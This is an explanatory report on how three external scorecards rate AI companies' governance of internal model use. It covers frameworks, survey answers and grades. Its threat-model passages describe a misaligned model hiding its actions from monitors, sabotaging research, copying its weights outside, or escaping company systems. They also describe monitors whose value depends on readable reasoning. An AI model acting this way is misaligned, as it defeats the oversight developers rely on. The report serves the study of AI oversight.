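# How external scorecards rate AI companies' governance of internal model use

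## What is internal deployment, and who grades companies on it?

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model by the company that built it, for example to write software, run experiments or produce training data for the next model. It is "broad" when many teams can use the model in their normal work. External deployment means making a model available to customers or the public. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use their newest models internally before releasing them, and sometimes instead of releasing them. Three public scorecards of AI companies' safety practices cover the governance of internal deployment, among other topics: AI Lab Watch, a website by Zach Stein-Perlman; the ratings by SaferAI, a French nonprofit; and the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

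Researchers define internal deployment differently. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the model-testing organisation Apollo Research, define it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, use nearly the same words but add that the system must already be doing useful work, which excludes tools still under construction. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object to "exclusively". Under that definition, a model stops counting once it goes on sale, even if it still writes the company's training code. They instead count any model whose work materially shapes the developer's research, development or infrastructure. This test seems to exclude a model that analyses users'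 private data inside the company, which is one of Kwon and Casper's examples. For governance, it is safer to define internal deployment broadly as any use by the developer, because releasing a model to customers does not remove its access to the company's own systems.

### A model at work before outsiders test it

A hypothetical company finishes training a model in early March. Within days its engineers are using the model as a coding agent, with permission to read the company's code, change experimental software and start training runs. In mid-April the company gives outside testers access. The testers find that the model can break into well-defended networks and sometimes hides its actions from the software that monitors it, so the company postpones the release.

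By then the model has been writing code for six weeks, including code in the tools that will train and test its successor. The postponement protects customers, but it doesn't affect the code already in place or reveal whether someone copied the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in March.

Parts of this sequence resemble a real case. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes the same model as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser without human guidance. Anthropic's staff therefore widely used a model with serious offensive cyber abilities before the public could use it.

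Companies have strong reasons to work in this order. Stix and colleagues point out that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour in an AI company, and a model that does part of their work helps the company build a better model sooner, which widens its lead. They also expect some companies to hold back releases for competitive advantage, so certain models might only ever be used internally. Anthropic has already reported that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average, according to Charnock and colleagues.

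METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argues in a short January 2025 essay, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, that the period before a model's public release is dangerous in its own right. Cars undergo crash tests and drugs undergo clinical trials before sale because the main danger is to the buyer. But a powerful model can endanger people who never buy it, and METR's staff describe several ways this could happen.

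Theft is the first risk to arise, because a model can be stolen as soon as it exists. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. Switching off internal access does not remove this risk, which is why METR's staff consider training a model much harder to reverse than using or releasing one.

Staff may also misuse a model, for ideological or practical reasons, and the version they use is often less restricted than the one customers get. Kwon and Casper note that companies use "helpful-only" models in-house, which comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. A fair argument for this is that employees are identifiable and work in an environment the company controls, whereas customers may be anonymous. But some employees can rewrite a model's standing instructions or connect it to other tools, so one insider, or one badly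 written prompt, can do more damage than most customers could.

Finally, the model itself may act on aims its developer did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. Inside a company, such a model could sabotage research, copy its weights to outside computers or try to win over human supporters. Stix and colleagues focus on scheming, in which a misaligned model hides its aims and works against safety measures. If a company unknowingly used a scheming model to automate AI research or replace safety researchers, the model could gain resources and influence over later models while appearing to do good work. The threat in this scenario depends on how capable the model is and how closely people check its output. Stix and colleagues therefore limit their report to highly advanced systems with broad abilities and exclude most small, specialised models.

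### Why outsiders see so little

When a company releases a model, customers complain about it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors study it. Kwon and Casper observe that internal use produces none of this, and that outsiders learn about it only when the company decides to share information. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, where the regulator sees protocols and results before a product reaches the market. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the European Union's main AI law covers internal deployment.

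Stix and colleagues think it plausible that companies use their internal models with little scrutiny and incomplete safeguards, but acknowledge that no public evidence confirms this or rules it out. Outsiders may be unable to tell a company with excellent internal controls from one with none.

To fill the gap, Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report on their internal models' abilities, uses, safeguards and governance. For example, companies would report how long a model typically works without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Companies have reasons to resist, since the answers could reveal research strategy to competitors, and details of monitoring could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and giving the sensitive parts to regulators or trusted auditors.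 They admit that this cannot protect a company whose practices turn out to be alarming, though secrecy is least justified in that case.

Giving outsiders access to a company's internal systems can be worth the effort. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. An outsider who read only Anthropic's published policies could hardly have found them.

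### What safety frameworks cover

Those published policies are nevertheless the main evidence outsiders have. A safety framework is a company's public document on how it will identify and manage severe risks from its models. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Twelve companies published frameworks after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the study behind SaferAI's ratings.

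Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. Typical examples in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, a model's ability to copy itself and run independently, and automated AI research. If the company's tests show that a model is near a threshold, the company must protect the weights better and add safeguards to the deployed product. Stelling and colleagues say that a good framework should also commit the company to pause development or deployment when it cannot meet the required level of protection.

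If a framework requires the test only before public release, the company has no result during the weeks of internal use, so no threshold has officially been crossed and the promised safeguards do not start. Several of those safeguards would be of little use in-house anyway. For example, a filter on customers' requests does not affect an engineer who works with an unfiltered version. Security for the weights does protect a model used internally, but the company has to know early enough that the model needs the stronger protection.

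METR's staff consider tests before release necessary, but they also ask companies to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use and to monitor that use. Stix and colleagues go further and recommend that frameworks cover internal deployment explicitly, with tests for scheming before internal use begins, tiered access for staff, and a dedicated team and board to oversee decisions.

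All such proposals are hard to apply in practice because internal deployment, unlike a public release, has no single date that a test can precede. Engineers may retrain a model and connect it to new tools continuously, and Kwon and Casper warn that a one-off assessment will soon be out of date. To address one part of the problem, Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies report benchmark results at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Without some rule of this kind, a framework that requires testing "before internal deployment" leaves the company to decide when a model has changed enough to count as new.

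### The three scorecards

The scorecards differ in what their makers read and in who does the judging.

| | AI Lab Watch | SaferAI ratings | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | Zach Stein-Perlman | SaferAI | Future of Life Institute |
| Active | April 2024 to September 2025 | Since 2024; updated July 2026 | Fourth edition, July 2026 |
| Companies | 7 | 12 | 9 |
| Evidence | Public information | Text of safety frameworks | Public documents and a company survey |
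| Who scores | Stein-Perlman | SaferAI researchers | Seven outside experts |
| Scale | 0–100%, weighted | 0–100%, 65 weighted criteria | A+ to F |

AI Lab Watch began as a one-person project, unfunded and unaffiliated according to *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024). It lists actions that companies could take to reduce extreme risks and gathers public information on whether they take them. One category covers preparation for scheming models, "especially during internal deployment", which makes the site unusually direct on the subject. Stein-Perlman calls the scores and their weights largely judgment calls and writes, "I endorse the words more than the numbers." When a reader asked why the site showed so many numbers despite these doubts, Stein-Perlman replied in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025) that they conveyed real information and were better than any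 existing substitute.

SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, used all public documents. Stelling and colleagues narrowed the evidence to frameworks, partly because companies that publish a lot had an advantage and partly because a research paper may describe something the company did only once. Two researchers assigned the initial scores, two others checked them across companies, and the team published its reasons for each one. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". This method makes the scores more consistent, but they measure only commitments on paper. A company will score badly if its good practices are unpublished, and it will score well if it writes a good framework, even if it ignores it. SaferAI also helped write the framework of one company it rates, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, and the team discloses this.

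The Future of Life Institute's staff collect evidence for the Index on 37 indicators in six graded subject areas, called domains. One indicator covers monitoring and control of models during internal use, and the company survey includes questions on internal deployment. Reviewers give each company a letter grade in each domain, and the institute averages the grades. The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so two reviewers can reach the same grade for different reasons. Five of the nine companies answered the 2026 survey, and the institute says it cannot verify what companies report.

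The three share material, so agreement among them does not amount to three separate findings. The Future of Life Institute takes the indicators for its Safety Frameworks domain from SaferAI and uses evidence that SaferAI's team supplied. For its Existential Safety domain, it uses AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research, and the institute's staff add later work and companies the list omits. Stelling and colleagues cite AI Lab Watch on how xAI's Grok 4 model compared with thresholds in xAI's draft framework.

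The institute's own panel does all of its scoring, so its judges are separate from SaferAI's. If both groups find a company's risk governance weak, they have reached similar views from much the same evidence, using the same list of what good governance contains. Their agreement is some check on careless or eccentric scoring, but it doesn't show whether the list is right or whether the company's documents describe what its engineers do with an unreleased model.

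## What did AI Lab Watch and SaferAI find in companies' published plans?

Both scorecards found very little in companies' published plans about controlling a misaligned model. Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch gave no company more than 8% for its preparations against scheming. Stelling and colleagues examined twelve safety frameworks for SaferAI and found a median score of 6% for measures against loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's wishes and the developer cannot stop it. SaferAI's study covers risk management in general, so only some of its scores are relevant to internal use.

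### AI Lab Watch's scores

Internal deployment falls mainly under a category called scheming risk prevention. A second category, preparation for extreme security, is also relevant. It asks companies to be ready to protect their weights and code from the world's most capable hacking organisations by the time AI greatly speeds up research. That speed-up would come from a company's own use of its models, possibly before any release. The site's last scores, before Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining it in September 2025, were:

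| | Scheming risk prevention | Extreme security | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4% | 3% | 70% |
| Google DeepMind | 8% | 5% | 52% |
| OpenAI | 3% | 0% | 35% |
| Meta | 2% | 0% | 25% |
| xAI | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 2% | 0% | 13% |
| DeepSeek | 2% | 0% | 8% |

The safety research column covers the extreme-risk research a company does and publishes, and the model access and mentoring it gives outside researchers. Anthropic can score 70% there and 4% on scheming because a company can publish a method for catching a scheming model without promising to use it on its own coding agents.

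The overall scores don't show this gap. AI Lab Watch (2025), as of July, gave scheming prevention 21% of the total weight and safety research 14%. Anthropic's overall score was 27%, the highest of the seven companies. About 9.5 of those points came from safety research, and only about 0.6 of a possible 21 came from scheming prevention.

AI Lab Watch's *What AI companies should do* describes what a company would have to do to score well. The company should test its models for the abilities they would need to scheme. By the time a model could plausibly scheme coherently, the company should be ready to control it, for instance by monitoring and auditing the model's work. The company should also run control evaluations, which test whether the safeguards around a model would hold even if the model tried to get past them.

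Stein-Perlman had already argued in 2024, in *Companies’ safety plans neglect risks from scheming AI*, that companies' plans were designed to address misuse. Under those plans, a company would notice a dangerous ability before external deployment and then stop people from getting access to it. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies joined, also called for risk assessment before external deployment. This approach works against customers with bad intentions, but a scheming model that is already writing the company's code could do harm without any customer having access to it.

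Google DeepMind probably leads partly because of its updated framework. Stein-Perlman welcomed its references to deceptive alignment (a model pretending to share its developer's aims) and to control, but called the framework "not very commitment-y". For example, DeepMind wrote that it "intend[s]" to evaluate its most powerful models regularly.

Gaps of a few points in this category are not a sound basis for ranking companies. Stein-Perlman trusted the site's words more than its numbers, and when a reader of the 2025 launch post asked what a score of 100% or 37% would mean, nobody in the thread answered. One of the site's designers defended the numbers more modestly there, saying they help readers find the parts worth reading about, such as those with very low scores. The scheming scores are useful in that way, but the site closed in 2025, so they don't show how companies handled the models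 of 2026.

### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024 and a second round in July 2025. In the second round Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Meta had risen from 14%, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind had fallen, according to MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025).

Those falls are weak evidence of worse risk management, because SaferAI used a wider range of evidence in the first round and only frameworks in the second. Stelling and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, which could no longer earn credit for the open-ended red-teaming it described in 2022, in which testers look for dangers nobody has listed in advance.

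The full study of twelve companies gives Anthropic 34% and OpenAI 33%. G42 follows with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each score 18%, xAI and NVIDIA each 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median is 18%. Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

The choice of evidence affects companies' rankings as well as their scores. SaferAI places Meta just above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch had DeepMind far ahead. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments. Meta's framework has more detail on how a model could cause a catastrophe and on monitoring after release, and DeepMind's leaves more to the company's discretion.

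SaferAI's 65 criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. None of the results that Stelling and colleagues report is a separate score for internal deployment. A company could therefore raise its total, for example by explaining better why it leaves certain risks out, without changing anything about the models its engineers use. The total shows how much general risk management a company has promised. Some parts of that also apply to a model in internal use:

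| What the framework should contain | Highest score | Other companies | Relevance to internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A schedule for repeated testing | Anthropic, 100% | Naver 90%; seven at 10% or below | Can catch a dangerous model before any release is planned |
| Security measures for weights | Amazon, 74% | xAI and Naver 0% | A thief can steal weights as soon as they exist |
| Measures against loss of control | OpenAI, 30% | Median 6% | In-house models may have access to code and training runs |
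| A policy to halt development | Four companies, 50% | Eight at 25% or below | Delaying a release does not stop internal use |
| An executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Nine at 0% | Someone with authority has to watch models before launch |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Seven at 0% | Outsiders cannot check in-house practice |

The testing schedule is the most useful of these, because internal deployment has no launch date to determine when to test. Anthropic specified both a fixed interval and an amount of additional computing power after which it would test. Naver's rule was to test every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. Both rules would apply even to a model the company never planned to sell.

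A few passages in the frameworks deal with internal use more directly. At its highest risk level, Meta's policy is that "Access is strictly limited to a small number of experts", which restricts who inside the company may use the model. Stelling and colleagues give Meta 75% for setting such security targets, but only 10% for the measures to achieve them. They give it 25% for proving that its safeguards work, noting that it commits to stress-testing them only for "models that are not being considered for external release".

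OpenAI and Google DeepMind also refer to AI research done by AI, which would normally happen in-house. One of OpenAI's thresholds is reached when a model produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. Google DeepMind includes "our own progress at accelerating ML R&D" in the evidence it will consider when assessing risk. Both commitments require the company to pay attention to what its models do for its own staff.

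### Loss of control

SaferAI looks for "assurance processes", methods for showing that a model will not cause harm even if it is able to. Most frameworks offer research plans instead. Anthropic promises to develop "an affirmative case" for safety but does not say how, and Google DeepMind is "actively researching approaches". OpenAI scores highest because it lists conditions that its safeguards should secure, such as that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. But a useful coding agent would fail that condition, and Stelling and colleagues point out that OpenAI gives no measurable test for it.

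Some companies leave the risk out or set no limit on it. Cohere excludes autonomy and self-replication because it says studies of them are immature. Google DeepMind calls its misalignment thresholds "exploratory" and attaches no criteria for acceptable risk to them. These positions accurately reflect the state of the science, and a precise number without evidence would be worse. But companies already give models real work while that research continues, so they need interim rules, and they can limit a model's access without first having a theory of misalignment.

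### Discretion

The frameworks also give companies a lot of discretion over whether to pause. Their promises to do so often include phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". xAI says it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". OpenAI makes a firmer promise to halt further development at its critical thresholds, but its framework does not cover withdrawing a model already in use. This omission is serious for internal deployment, because a company may already be using the model when it gets the test result.

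Several companies also measure risk against their competitors. Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer released an equally dangerous model without them, since Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. Stelling and colleagues warn that such clauses could lower standards across the industry. They also cite the reply of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could disadvantage careful companies. The case for measuring risk against competitors is weak for misalignment inside a company, whatever its merits for public releases. A terrorist who can already get help from one chatbot gains little from a second, but a competitor's carelessness does not make a company's own scheming model any less dangerous to that company's systems.

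### Oversight

In banking and nuclear power, companies separate the people who assess risks from the people who want to proceed. Few AI companies have documented an equivalent. Only Anthropic has a dedicated executive risk officer, and it is unclear whether that person makes decisions or checks them. Only G42 has a formal risk committee of managers. OpenAI scores 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and recommends next steps, but its leaders may decide without the group. OpenAI and Naver are the only companies that score well for a board committee responsible for AI risk.

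Protection for staff who raise concerns may matter more for internal use than for released products, since employees are often the only people who can see a problem. Anthropic scores 90% for this protection. Its policy lets staff report breaches anonymously, protects them from retaliation and lets them take complaints about the risk officer to the board. Microsoft and xAI score 75%, and eight companies score 10% or less.

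Governance is also where companies could improve most by copying one another. Stelling and colleagues calculate a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best practice found at any company on every criterion. The ceiling is 51% overall. It is 75% in governance, where the median score is 20%, and 28% in risk analysis, where the median is 17%. They explain the difference by noting that audits and risk committees have a long history in other industries, whereas nobody yet has good methods for measuring the risks of advanced AI.

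The ceiling probably overstates what is easy to achieve. It combines the highest of twelve companies' scores on each of 65 criteria, so it reflects overly generous scoring as well as real differences between companies. Also, 24 of the top scores come from companies outside the five that Stelling and colleagues treat as leaders in AI ability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). The researchers acknowledge that firms with weaker models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to keep them.

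### Whether written commitments are worth grading

The main objection to SaferAI's method is that companies may not do what they commit to in writing. Stelling and colleagues accept this, noting that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. The scores also reflect only whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company can earn credit for a capability threshold that is too high to catch anything, or for hiring an auditor who lacks the necessary expertise.

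A more recent case shows how much a score based on documents can miss. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that, over eleven months, it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic was the company with SaferAI's highest score, and outsiders learned of the exchanges because it chose to report them. The case does not by itself show that Anthropic broke a promise in its framework.

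SaferAI replies that companies ought to publish these commitments, so a framework that omits them is inadequate whatever the company does in private. Outsiders can examine a published commitment before anything goes wrong, and they can see when a company weakens it. Some commitments now have legal force. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish frameworks that also cover internal deployment. It sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though what would count as a violation is still unclear.

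This is a good defence of grading commitments, and the law strengthens it. If a company can be fined for breaking its own promises, its lawyers have a reason to write vague ones. Losing marks for the word "may" gives the company some reason to be specific. Still, a low score is good evidence only that a company has promised little, and a high score doesn't show whether it does what it promised. Stelling and colleagues say that outsiders cannot settle this without independent audits.

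The external audits that companies have promised so far are limited. G42 commits to annual external audits of its compliance. Anthropic commits to roughly annual outside reviews, but limits them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that staff had followed the steps without judging whether the safeguards worked. None of the twelve companies promises to let outside evaluators write reports independently and publish them without interference.

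## What has the AI Safety Index found about internal use?

The AI Safety Index has found few safeguards on the internal use of AI models, though it found more in 2026 than in 2025. In Summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no working safeguards against misaligned models inside any of the seven companies it graded. By Summer 2026, it had found public plans or commitments at four of nine companies, and a fifth described its safeguards in the survey. In both editions, no company scored above D+ in the domain that covers internal monitoring.

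The Future of Life Institute published the first edition of the index in December 2024. It says the survey for the second edition was shorter and focused more on subjects that companies rarely disclose, including internal deployment. The first edition therefore probably paid less attention to internal use, but the comparison doesn't show whether that edition covered the subject at all.

The Summer 2026 edition covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. The Future of Life Institute describes the Index as biannual and published both earlier winter editions in December, so a newer edition may be due.

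### What the institute looks for

Since Summer 2025 the institute has used an indicator called "Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions", one of four in the Existential Safety domain. The other three cover a company's overall safety strategy, its technical safety research and its support for outside researchers.

To do well on the indicator, a company needs concrete plans tied to specific capability thresholds. It should also publish its methods for control evaluations and have a procedure for investigating a model that may be scheming. General statements about monitoring are not enough, and research on monitoring counts only if the company explains whether and how it will use the results.

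The indicator covers misalignment but not the theft of a model's weights or misuse by staff. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting weights, because they rarely disclose this. Its indicator on tests for dangerous abilities did not fill the gap in Summer 2025, because companies revealed so little about internal use that the institute limited the indicator to external deployment.

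The survey has three questions on internal deployment. It distinguishes broad deployment from "development access", which is only for teams that are testing or improving the model. The questions are:

- **Timing:** Did outside testers finish before or after broad internal deployment? A company can also answer "partial" if the tests for scheming, cyberattacks and situational awareness (a model's understanding of its own circumstances) all came first.
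- **Required testing:** What does the company require for broad internal deployment? The options range from no formal requirements to the same effort as for a public release.
- **Safeguards:** Which of five listed safeguards does the company require? They are filters against misuse, restricted access to helpful-only models, logs kept for at least 30 days, analysis of all internal interactions for abnormal activity, and live monitoring that can change suspicious outputs.

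A company can truthfully answer "before" to the timing question even if a smaller group of its staff used the model before any outside test, so the question misses some of the earliest internal use.

### Plans and promises in 2025

In its Summer 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute separately listed each company's stated plans for controlling its models and the safeguards it had in operation. Only Google DeepMind had any plan, which the institute called an early sketch without technical details.

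Google DeepMind's sketch concerned models that could reason well enough to undermine human control if nobody took further precautions. The company proposed using an automated monitor to check such a model's written reasoning, which works only while that reasoning reveals what the model is doing. If a model became able to reason in ways a monitor could not follow, further measures might be necessary, and the company was still researching them.

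The framework also called for control evaluations and a documented argument that the risk from a deceptive model was low enough. In Winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute attributed that passage to the framework's previous version, which suggests that Google DeepMind had dropped it.

The institute found no control plan at OpenAI or Anthropic in 2025, but it recorded a relevant clause from each company's framework. OpenAI's clause applies when a model reaches the "High" threshold for cybersecurity. The company must then have strong safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. It gives four examples:

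- an AI monitor that supervises the model's actions
- human approval of those actions
- reasoning that people can read and trust
- a permanent log that the company checks for evidence of harm

These are only illustrations, so OpenAI could choose different safeguards.

Anthropic's clause applied once AI could fully automate the work of its junior researchers. The company would then identify the most immediate risks from misaligned models and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels, for example through monitoring.

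OpenAI's clause was more useful than Anthropic's for governing internal deployment. It names internal deployment explicitly, and a model could plausibly reach OpenAI's threshold before it could replace a researcher. Anthropic's threshold seems late, because a model that does only part of a junior researcher's job may already have access to training code. Both clauses were conditional promises, though, and neither shows what safeguards the companies had in 2025.

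Survey answers from the same edition also qualify the finding that no company had working safeguards. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) reported that it required all five listed safeguards, and xAI reported that it kept logs. The Future of Life Institute published these answers in an appendix, but its evidence sheet listed "None found" for both companies. The sheet is therefore better evidence that companies had published nothing about safeguards than that they had none.

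The Winter 2025 edition added little about internal use. The Future of Life Institute included Alibaba Cloud for the first time and found no control plan there. It recorded the same clauses for OpenAI and Anthropic as before, and it no longer listed working safeguards separately.

The main new entry was for Z.ai, which had no public plan but described its emergency preparations in the survey. It reported that it could roll a model back to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours and restrict a model's abilities. It had also held a live emergency drill and had a response plan with a named incident commander. These preparations would help once somebody noticed that a model was dangerous, but a scheming model would try to hide the danger.

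### New evidence in 2026

Five companies' entries changed in Summer 2026. The biggest change was at OpenAI, where the Future of Life Institute found a public plan for the first time. The plan included an AI monitor that was already running on internal coding agents. Anthropic had promised to log and analyse all critical development work once its models reached a higher threshold. Google DeepMind had promised to consider internal deployment when assessing certain models, and Meta had promised to report on the risks of internal use. Z.ai described its safeguards only in the survey. The institute found no public plan at xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

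This is progress since 2025, but most of the new public material consists of promises. OpenAI's monitor is the clearest example of a safeguard in use.

The Risk Assessment domain contains further evidence about what companies test:

- OpenAI tested its GPT-5.5 model on recorded work from its internal coding agents, using simulated responses from the tools. Its tests suggested that the model was slightly more misaligned than earlier ones, but found no evidence of severe misalignment.
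- Anthropic included a trial review of internal use in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.7.
- Google DeepMind had outside testers use scenarios that imitated internal AI research, to see whether its model would sabotage the work.

These tests are directly relevant to internal deployment, but their value depends partly on whether the company finishes them before broad use begins.

### What companies told the survey

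The table gives the companies' answers in all three surveys. "Probable" marks answers matched to a company only by the layout of the published table.

| Company and edition | When outside tests ended | Testing required for broad internal use | Safeguards required |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Summer 2025 | After broad internal use began (probable) | Extra safeguards for models at or approaching the "Critical" threshold | Same answer |
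| OpenAI, Winter 2025 | After | Same as Summer 2025 | Same answer |
| OpenAI, Summer 2026 | After | No fixed level given; more work under way as cyber abilities grow | Monitoring of internal coding agents |
| Z.ai, Summer 2025 | Partly before (probable) | Formal, but less strict than for release | All five |
| Z.ai, Winter 2025 (probable) | Partly before | Same effort as for release | Restricted helpful-only access; logs |
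| Z.ai, Summer 2026 | No outside tests | Formal, but less strict than for release | All except restricted helpful-only access |
| xAI, Summer 2025 | No answer (probable) | No formal requirements | Logs |
| xAI, Winter 2025 (probable) | Before | No formal requirements | Misuse filters; restricted helpful-only access |
| Anthropic, Winter 2025 | No answer | No answer | Depends on the product, type of harm and use |
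| Meta, Summer 2026 | Before | No answer | No answer |

Google DeepMind completed two of the surveys without answering any of these questions, and Anthropic left all three blank in Summer 2026. The Future of Life Institute's evidence sheet for that edition nevertheless cites a survey answer from Anthropic about its "nuanced rigorous approach" to safeguards. That answer appears in the Winter 2025 survey, so the institute's staff probably carried it over.

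Z.ai's answers show that a ticked box is weak evidence of what a company does. Within about a year, the company reported five safeguards, then two, then four. It also first said it required less testing for internal use than for release, then the same amount, then less again. Z.ai may have changed its practices that often, or different employees may have understood the questions differently. The institute cannot tell which, because it does not verify the answers.

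OpenAI gave the most informative answers. Its 2025 answers covered only models at or approaching the "Critical" threshold, and it said it had none at that level. In 2026, it explained that a misaligned model that works independently for long periods could use strong cyber abilities to escape the company's systems or sabotage research.

### When outside testing ended

In summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal deployment, but the institute's own evidence contradicts this. Meta told the institute that its outside tests ended before broad internal deployment, and the grading sheet for external testing records this. For Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the sheet lists the timing as "Not specified".

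OpenAI answered that outside testers finished only after a period of broad internal use. For GPT-5.5, these testers included government institutes in the US and the UK, as well as Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage.

The institute concludes that this left the period of internal use "largely unassessed". That goes further than OpenAI's answer. The outside testers had access to early versions of the model, so they may have started testing before broad use began. OpenAI also ran its own tests and monitored its coding agents. But the company could not have used the complete outside results when it decided to give many teams access, which is a serious weakness if those results are supposed to inform the decision.

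OpenAI also reported a pilot arrangement that may suit internal use better. METR was regularly assessing the risks of automated AI research and loss of control, though it did not evaluate GPT-5.5 directly.

### The grades

The institute does not publish a separate grade for internal monitoring. The closest available grade is for the whole Existential Safety domain:

| | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
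|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D | D | D+ |
| OpenAI | F | D | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | D- | D | D |
| All other companies graded | F | F | F |

In the Summer 2026 edition, the institute writes that no company exceeds C-. This is true but misleading, because the highest grade in its table is D+.

These grades are a poor guide to how companies govern internal use. In Summer 2025, Google DeepMind was the only company with a rough control plan, yet Anthropic received a higher grade, and one reviewer praised Anthropic's research on scheming. OpenAI received an F despite its clause on internal deployment, because reviewers were concerned about departures from its safety teams and unmet research commitments. Its grade rose to a D in Winter 2025, although the institute recorded the same clause. In Summer 2026, reviewers put the three leading companies ahead of the rest only because of their safety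 research and their support for outside researchers.

Letter grades can also exaggerate small differences. In Summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a D- for a domain score of 0.77 and OpenAI an F for a score of 0.67, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

Even a large improvement in internal monitoring might have little effect on a company's overall grade. Reviewers decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, but equal weights give a rough idea. The indicator would count for a quarter of its domain, and the domain counts for a sixth of the overall score:

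1/4 × 1/6 = 1/24

Improving from F (0) to A (4.0) on this indicator would then raise a company's domain score by a full point, but its overall score by only about 0.17 (4.0 ÷ 24). In Summer 2026, Anthropic led OpenAI by 0.38 points overall, more than twice that amount. An extra 0.17 would still have raised OpenAI's score from 2.28 to 2.45 and its grade from C to C+.

### The problem of grading disclosure

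The institute acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor safeguards from poor disclosure, because companies control most of the evidence. An honest answer may therefore hurt a company more than silence.

The index's treatment of OpenAI in Summer 2026 somewhat supports that concern. The Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment before broad use instead of afterwards. It gave no such advice to Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which had not disclosed when their outside tests ended. Meta reported assessing these risks before broad use, but the institute did not mention this among the company's achievements.

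The grades show no clear penalty for honesty. OpenAI received a C+ for Risk Assessment in Summer 2026, the same as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the institute described it as the leader in that domain. In the Winter 2025 survey, xAI admitted having no formal requirements for internal use, and it received an F for Existential Safety. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not answer the survey and also received Fs. But reviewers' individual grades are confidential, so a small penalty could have gone unnoticed.

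Companies get some credit for taking part in the survey. Participation is one of ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain, and with equal weights it could add at most about 0.07 points to the overall score. But a company may receive this credit without revealing anything about its internal use, because it can submit the survey and leave the questions on internal deployment blank, as Google DeepMind did twice.

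The institute could discourage companies from skipping questions by treating an unanswered question as a lack of evidence that the safeguard exists. It could also give the same advice to every company that has not reported finishing outside tests before broad internal use. OpenAI would still receive criticism for its answer, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind would no longer avoid criticism by not answering.

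## How have the companies responded?

Since summer 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed more about how they govern internal use of their models. Most of their new promises depend on thresholds the companies judge for themselves, and all four have weakened earlier promises to pause. New laws and the companies' experience explain these changes at least as well as the scorecards do.

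### Answering the survey

Five companies answered the AI Safety Index survey in Winter 2025 and five in Summer 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Z.ai answered both times. Meta was the only American company that did not respond in 2025, according to *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025). It responded in 2026, when xAI failed to respond for the first time since the first edition. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud answered neither survey, and Mistral, which the institute first graded in 2026, did not answer that year.

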